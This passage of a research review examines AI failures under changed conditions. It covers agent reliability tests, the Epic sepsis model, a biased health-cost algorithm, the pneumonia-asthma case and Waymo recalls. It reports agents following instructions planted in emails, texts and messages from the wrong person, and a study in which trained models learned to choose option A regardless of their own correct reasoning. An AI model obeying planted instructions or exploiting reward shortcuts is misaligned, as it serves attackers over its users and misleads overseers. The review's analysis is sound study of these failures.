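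The results also depend on details of the experimental design. Instructions planted in an email reduced the number of successes by 3.6%, while instructions planted in a text message reduced it by 24.3%. A low score for one hazard could therefore reflect where the researchers put it.

### Failures when nothing has changed

Language model agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent that solves a task in 70% of attempts is run once in the original environment and once in a changed one, it will succeed in the first and fail in the second 21% of the time, even if the change has no effect. Studies need many tasks or repeated runs to separate the effect of a change from this variation.

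An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each desktop task in a set. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. Rewriting the instructions to state the criteria for success raised the share of tasks it solved in all of three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%, so ambiguous instructions explain part of the inconsistency. Cosmetic changes to the screen also affected some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when nothing changed, and 55.7% when two of the runs had cosmetic changes.

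The newest models are somewhat inconsistent even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for which researchers at Google wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as counting objects in a picture. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a set, a model had to answer each of its four questions four times and get all 16 answers right. The five models passed 85.8% of the sets on average.

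This drop is smaller than independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, and 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the scores are weak evidence about performance on easy questions. Individual volunteers answered the original question in each set correctly 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested how consistent they were.

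Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups: consistency across runs, robustness to changes, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limits on the harm failures cause. They applied these measures to 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability.

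One of their measures shows how much such a finding depends on definitions. If an agent solves task $t$ in a fraction $\hat p_t$ of runs, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always solves it or never solves it. If a model always failed a task and its successor solves it in four runs out of five, the score drops from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to keep reliability separate from ability, but a real improvement in ability can therefore lower the consistency score.

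Most of the models coped well with tool errors and with changes to the format of data, such as renamed fields or different date formats. This is consistent with the large losses in AGNI, because a renamed field usually leaves the agent's plan workable, while AGNI selects changes that break it. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning caused more trouble for many of the models. The models improved at matching their stated confidence to their average success rate, but on the general assistant tasks they did not clearly improve at identifying which of their attempts had failed.

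### Whether stronger models lose less

Whether more capable models are more fragile depends partly on how one measures the loss. In BACKDROP, the five models with the highest clean scores fall from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards are present, and the five with the lowest fall from 44.0% to 19.5%. The strongest models lose almost twice as many percentage points, but a slightly smaller share of their successes, about 50% against 56%. Lia and Roy Dipta emphasise the loss in points, which can give the impression that more capable models are more fragile. With the hazards present, the strongest models still complete more than twice as many tasks as the weakest.

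In AGNI, stronger models other than GPT-5.4-mini generally lose a much smaller share. The results probably differ because the two tests demand different things. In BACKDROP, the ambiguous error does less damage to stronger models, while requests from the wrong person or for actions in other apps do more damage to them. Claude Fable 5.1 loses only 0.4 percentage points to the ambiguous error but 51 to requests from the wrong person. DeepSeek V3.2, which starts at 58.6%, loses about 20 points to each. Greater skill helps an agent diagnose a technical problem, but it does not determine whose instructions the agent should follow. Stronger agents also come across more of the planted messages, so they have more opportunities to follow them.

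Models with similar scores in a clean environment can score very differently when the environment changes. GPT-6 Astra falls from 90.8% of all tasks to 72.5%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from 92.4% to 27.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, falls from 92.5% to 29.5%. Conclusions about a developer's models may therefore not hold for its next generation, and several of these experiments used models that are no longer current.

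| Study | What changes | Where the agent works | Newest models include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A condition that a successful run relied on | Real software on a command line | GPT-5.5 |
| Lia and Roy Dipta | Messages, records and one ambiguous error | Simulated apps | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| Hu and colleagues | Responses from tools | Workplaces imitated by a language model | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
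| Rabanser and colleagues | Wording, data formats and tool errors | Assistant tasks and simulated customer service | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Kelly and colleagues | Details of a question | Single questions without tools | Gemini 4 Carbon |

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than their models in the first four rows. Kelly and colleagues' results are the most recent, but they concern questions with a single answer, so they cannot show how current agents respond when a plan stops working partway through a task.

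Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had five models collect keys on a grid in a game that combined hidden rules, unreliable sensors and conditions that shifted during play. They report that weaker models sometimes outperformed stronger ones. On the largest grid, however, GPT-5 mini won 30% of its 50 games and GPT-5.2 won 26%, a difference of only two wins. The main results also include no matching games without the disturbances, so they don't show how much the disturbances lowered the models' performance.

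### How training can select the wrong rule

Experiments on finished models rarely show why an agent behaves as it does, because researchers can see little of how the developers trained it. In two studies, researchers instead trained small language models themselves, using rewards that were correct for every training example.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, first taught a model to behave in two ways. It was given school science questions, each preceded by the label A or B. As "Alice", the model answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. After this stage, it chose each name about half the time.

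The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. Accuracy under that label rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. The model had learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Training on label B instead made it answer as Bob and fail under label A.

A simple model explains this. Let $w_i$ be the probability of choosing behaviour $i$, set by an adjustable number $\eta_i$ so that $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and let $r_i$ be the average reward of that behaviour in training. Moving each $\eta_i$ in the direction that most increases the expected reward gives

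$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\left(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\right)$$

Behaviours with above-average reward become more probable. If Alice and Bob are equally likely and earn 0.6 and 0 under label A, the average is 0.3, so $\eta$ rises at a rate of 0.15 for Alice and falls at the same rate for Bob. The formula does not depend on what Alice does under label B.

The same thing happened in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two real types of question, reading comprehension and science. In another version, the labels were years, and the model had learned behaviours that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved the results for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero by design, because none of the behaviours answered questions from that year. Barzdukas and colleagues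 present their models as artificial demonstrations that such failures are possible, and the experiments do not measure how often ordinary training produces the required mixture.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, much as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level. A model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A. The researchers did not plant any alternative behaviour. In the test, the correct answer could be in any position.

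Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the answers shuffled in training, it got about 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems, but the Llama result shows that size alone did not prevent a model from learning the shortcut of choosing A.

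Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong option. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that the difference between two prices was $2, which was option D, and then chose A. A language model acting as judge found this mismatch in 66% of that model's answers. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found the mismatch in 19%. The rate is uncertain, but under either check the low accuracy was not simply due to the model losing its ability to do the maths.

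The habit of choosing option A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training with shuffled answers. When asked to choose between an honest and a violent way of earning money, the model picked the violent one in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B.

Mishra and colleagues then continued the training with shuffled answers. Some models recovered on the maths problems, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of the general knowledge questions. A developer who tests a repaired model only on the kind of problem used to repair it could miss a shortcut that still affects its other answers.

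## Studies comparing field performance with developers' figures

Studies of field performance check whether a finished system does as well as its developer reported. Conditions in the field differ from those in training without the deliberate changes that researchers made in the experiments above. In medicine, researchers usually use external validation, testing the system on cases from a place or time that its developer did not use. Developers' own figures often come from an internal test on cases held back from training. That test can expose a system that has merely memorised its examples, but it reveals little about performance in other conditions, because the held-back cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

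These studies commonly measure performance by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A warning system for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the medical records software sold by the US company Epic Systems. It recalculates each hospital patient's risk score several times an hour and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the first version with data from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

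In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the sample as 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases, whereas random alerts on the same share of patients would have caught 18%. Of the patients with alerts, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

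In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's objection that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Epic also objected that they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught no more than 33% of cases, and probably fewer. The AUROC would have stayed the same, because it takes every threshold into account. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed. The researchers had apparently reported the same result less favourably, since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

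Epic and the Michigan researchers also identified sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The drop to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of changing the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the scores included.

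A second Michigan study isolated the effect of timing in 77,000 adults. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model did well on Michigan patients when late scores counted, so an unfamiliar population is unlikely to be the main reason for its poor results.

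The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflected what clinicians already believed. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already think a patient may have sepsis, so these orders are a good proxy for sepsis over a whole hospital stay but come too late for an early warning.

The first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Conditions within a hospital can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose by 43% although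 the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure accuracy.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Three studies tested it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical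 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local training at three hospitals around Boston.

| Study | Model | Hospital visits | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Patients with alerts who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2021 | Version 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Version 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
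| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, local training | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, local training | 198,494 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, no local training | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so the large gap between its figure and the field results has closed. The second version also performed better than the first in all four health systems that ran both.

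Comparing the 2021 figure of 0.63 directly with the newer ones would exaggerate the improvement. The 2026 studies define sepsis differently, and the definition alone can change the AUROC substantially. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three common definitions. The newer studies also include patients who went home from the emergency department, who accounted for 68% of the visits at Mass General Brigham. Most of these patients are easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

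The second version depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the definition used in the table when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first order for lactic acid, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

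False alarms remain common. Staff in the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual way of calculating the AUROC overstates the performance of models that update their predictions. It uses one score per patient: the highest shortly before sepsis for those who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. A nurse who sees an alert doesn't know which score will be used. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the model's predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The other two studies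 also assessed individual predictions but reported much higher values, of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 to 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues used a model without local training and a different way of averaging, and nobody has established which difference explains the gap.

As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. The results from 2021 and 2024 therefore no longer describe Epic's current product, but they still describe the version that many hospitals use.

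### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

A system can match its developer's figures and still fail if those figures measure the wrong thing. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

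The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the programme was for people with complex health needs, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport, poverty and discrimination, which reduce the care that Black patients receive. Because the scores were based on cost, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the health system enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

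Obermeyer and colleagues used two methods to estimate the effect of correcting the target. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the health system's own data. The group selected by predicted cost was 14.1% Black, while the group selected by predicted chronic conditions was 26.7% Black. The second comparison is a better guide to what a new target can achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known when an algorithm makes its predictions.

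This was a misspecified objective, and it caused harm without any distribution shift. An external validation that checked only the cost predictions would not have revealed the problem. Leaving health out of the objective did less damage than the worst case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because sicker patients tend to cost more to treat.

### Good outcomes that depended on treatment

A flaw that researchers found in the 1990s would also have been hard to detect by external validation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a simpler program that produced readable rules had learned from the same kind of data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from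 pneumonia.

The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. The records thus gave the risk for asthma patients who receive intensive care,

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, intensive care})$$

whereas a decision to send someone home depends on

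$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, treated at home})$$

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care and 30% would die at home. A model trained on the records would predict a risk of about 5%, which is accurate only while these patients receive intensive care. If a hospital then sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low, and 30% of them would die.

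Testing on held-back patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients received intensive care too. A test at another hospital would not reveal it either if doctors there treated asthma in the same way. The model lacks the same kind of information as the medical AI in Bellot and colleagues' example, whose training data did not show how some patients would respond at a particular blood pressure.

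The project's researchers noticed the rule before any model guided treatment. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern and could have corrected it, but they kept the networks out of the planned trial because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method whose weights people can read and change. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 patients, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The team suspects that prompt, aggressive treatment explains these patterns as well.

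Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana points out that the unmodified model is a good one for a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen under normal care. It needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Every readable method that Caruana and colleagues describe learned the asthma pattern because it improves predictions on the records. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure, meaning that the best predictor for the training data is the wrong one for the intended use. They contrast it with underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many predictors that do equally well on the usual test but behave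 differently elsewhere.

This is the ambiguity that Shah and colleagues describe for a network's parameters. D'Amour and colleagues looked for it in training procedures of the kind companies use in products. They trained the same system several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. The resulting predictors scored about the same on the usual test but differed on stress tests, which probe specific behaviour that the usual test does not cover. Some stress tests compare results for different groups of people, some use data that differ from the training data in a known way, and others alter one feature of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not. A structural problem should have made all the predictors do badly in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation between predictors in all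 the applications they tested: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

These were developers' experiments, not field studies, but they affect how far a field result applies. An external validation tests one trained predictor, and a predictor retrained on the same data may behave differently in the field even if it gets the same score on the usual test. The second version of the Epic model raises a similar problem. Each hospital that trains it locally has a different predictor, so a good result at one hospital is only indirect evidence about the others.

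Stress tests can also expose structural failures. Researchers could have changed only the asthma entry in patient records and seen the neural network's predicted risk fall, but they would first have had to think of testing asthma.

### A target-recognition trial

The best-known military example comes from a few remarks by one official, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force, which Defense One reported in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

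According to Simpson, 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers. The figure does not show how accurate its developers expected it to be, although people sometimes describe the result as a drop from an expected accuracy of 90%. The mismatch between the program's confidence and its accuracy is still serious, because an operator who relied on that confidence would have had no warning that the program was failing.

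Little else is public. The report does not name the program or give the number of images, the definition of a correct answer or the accuracy with the original sensor. Defense One describes the targets as surface-to-surface missiles, while HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes them as surface-to-air missiles. The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. The trial is an example of a capability failure under distribution shift, but its figures are too poorly documented to show how large such losses usually are.

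### Finding the cause when people make the decisions

Field comparisons have an advantage over the experiments with games and software agents because they measure real losses in cases that nobody designed to produce a failure. But a new hospital usually brings different patients, equipment, habits and record-keeping all at once, and researchers cannot tell from the overall drop in performance which of these matters. The most informative studies kept most things fixed. For example, the Michigan researchers reanalysed the same scores with different time limits, and Obermeyer and colleagues retrained an algorithm on the same data with a new target.

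Most of the systems in these studies also advise people who then decide what to do, which complicates the measurements. Under the definition of sepsis in the 2026 studies, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and the patient could then count as a case because of the alert. This may have inflated the results of Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, in which the hospitals were using the alerts, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when they introduced the second version. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by testing scores that clinicians could not see.

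Accuracy also does not show whether patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked the Epic model to better outcomes. It compared periods before and after alerts began, identifying sepsis cases from billing codes, and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis afterwards. But staff who had become more aware of sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Crash rates for driverless cars measure harm more directly, because the car carries out its own decisions.

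Doctors' judgement did little to correct the health-cost algorithm. Doctors saw further information about the patients it flagged and helped decide who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

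## Incident reports from driverless cars and software agents

A driverless car or a software agent usually acts before anyone can review its decisions. After an accident, the developer or a government investigator may work out what the system detected, what it did next and why.

A driverless car usually relies on perception software to find and label objects in the sensor data, then prediction software to estimate where each object will go, and then planning software to choose a path. Engineers train much of this software on data but also write rules and set priorities by hand, which makes accidents harder to diagnose. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of training, so it cannot explain a fault in a hand-written rule. A hand-written rule that sets the wrong priority is closer to a misspecified objective. Developers seldom disclose which part failed or whether it was learned, so most classifications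 of these accidents are tentative.

### Waymo's recalls

The fullest series of reports concerns Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it fixes the defect by installing a software update itself. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the recall of June 2026 as Waymo's sixth, and two more followed in November. The third recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), concerned software that Waymo had replaced six months earlier.

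| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it backwards at an angle | Software |
| June 2024 | 672 | An empty car hit a utility pole in an alley | Software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Software |
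| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into floodwater | Limits on where and when cars operate; final remedy pending at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered closed freeway construction zones | Software and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips; final remedy pending |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software |

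In its filings of December 2025, May 2026 and June 2026, Waymo reported that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, though it affected their behaviour only in certain circumstances. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank in all three filings, so outsiders know about the causes only from its descriptions of the defects and remedies.

### Getting out of a school bus's way

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In September 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to software features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited, the software could classify it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and would then move it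 out of the way.

Those features were not new, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Presumably the older method had rarely led the software to classify a waiting car as blocking a stopped bus, so the wrong order of priorities had done no visible harm. The streets had not changed, but one part of the software was now receiving different information from another. For the receiving part, this was a distribution shift that Waymo itself had caused.

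In this case, the car's predictions were wrong, which is a capability failure, but its priorities were also misspecified, because a car should stay stopped for a school bus even if it is in someone's way. The case does not fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation, because Waymo's designers deliberately gave the car the goal of not obstructing priority vehicles. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritises getting out of the way over remaining stationary for the bus. If Waymo had corrected only the predictions, another prediction error could have caused the same failure.

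The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

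A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry began on 6 November 2026 and covered 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. Cars were therefore still passing school buses after that date, but the remedy may have made this less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before that date, while the inquiry opened nearly twelve months after it. With constant driving and reporting, slightly more than half of the incidents would have fallen in the later period even if the remedy had cut the monthly rate by 80%. The later incidents may also have other causes.

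### Water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that a car on a faster road may slow but not stop for such water, and could then lose control.

The car therefore had the information it needed, and it would have passed a test of its sensors alone. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap in software agents, some of which detected a change in their surroundings but failed to revise their plan. Waymo does not explain what slowing down was meant to achieve. Its designers may have been reluctant to have cars stop on fast roads, where another vehicle could hit them from behind. The filing is consistent with either a misspecified objective, where the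 software gave that danger too much weight relative to the water, or a capability failure, where it had no adequate way to judge depth or plan a response.

Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the car's operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and changes to its maps to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions reduce encounters with floodwater but don't improve how a car responds to it, so their success depends on how well Waymo can predict where water will collect. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA replied by asking for an amended report that described one.

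### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a pre-planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way.

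In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the Bay Area its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a capability failure, but a car that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid another hazard is following a misspecified priority. Waymo does not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars had each problem. For Phoenix, it reports only that the cars failed to recognise the closure signs.

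Waymo's remedy addressed both possibilities. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority among freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

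The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). In the three later events, the cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

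California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame event to 5 November. KQED's report of 17 November places it in the previous week, which matches the incident involving three cars on 9 November. If KQED's dating is right, the cars failed after the latest update, not before it.

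In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them, often while someone clears debris or deals with an accident ahead. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a driver who has never seen one will usually still slow down and stay behind. A Waymo car in a traffic break briefly used the shoulder to try to get past, until an officer blocked it. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally sensible, and the car apparently did not recognise that the police were driving slowly on purpose. This suggests a capability failure, though Waymo has given no detailed account of the car's reasoning.

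Planned roadworks can be mapped, but a traffic break happens without notice and can occur on any freeway, so Waymo can exclude traffic breaks from the operational design domain only by keeping its cars off freeways altogether. In mid-November, for the second time in 2026, the company paused freeway trips nationwide, in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes. The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for a decision.

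On 19 November, Waymo filed its recall for the closed lanes and another about police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A signal to stop still applies when a passing truck hides the officer, so the car needs to retain it. This looks like a capability failure, since the car had been following the right instruction. Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November.

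Waymo called the freeway events largely isolated, whereas the DMV called them recurring. The numbers support the DMV on one point, since cars kept making the same kind of mistake after a remedy meant to prevent it. They cannot settle how often it happens. The AI Incident Database (2026) groups the 13 events of April and May into a single incident, so even the count depends on who is counting. A failure rate also needs a denominator:

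$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{closed zones entered}}{\text{closed zones encountered}}$$

The filings report 13 entries into closed lanes but not how many construction zones the cars encountered, so the failure rate is unknown. Thirteen entries in 100 encounters would mean that the cars could barely handle construction zones, while 13 in 100,000 would mean that they nearly always could. Waymo's claim to have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers does not help establish the rate, because the company reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and they therefore do not affect that statistic.

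### Too many questions at once

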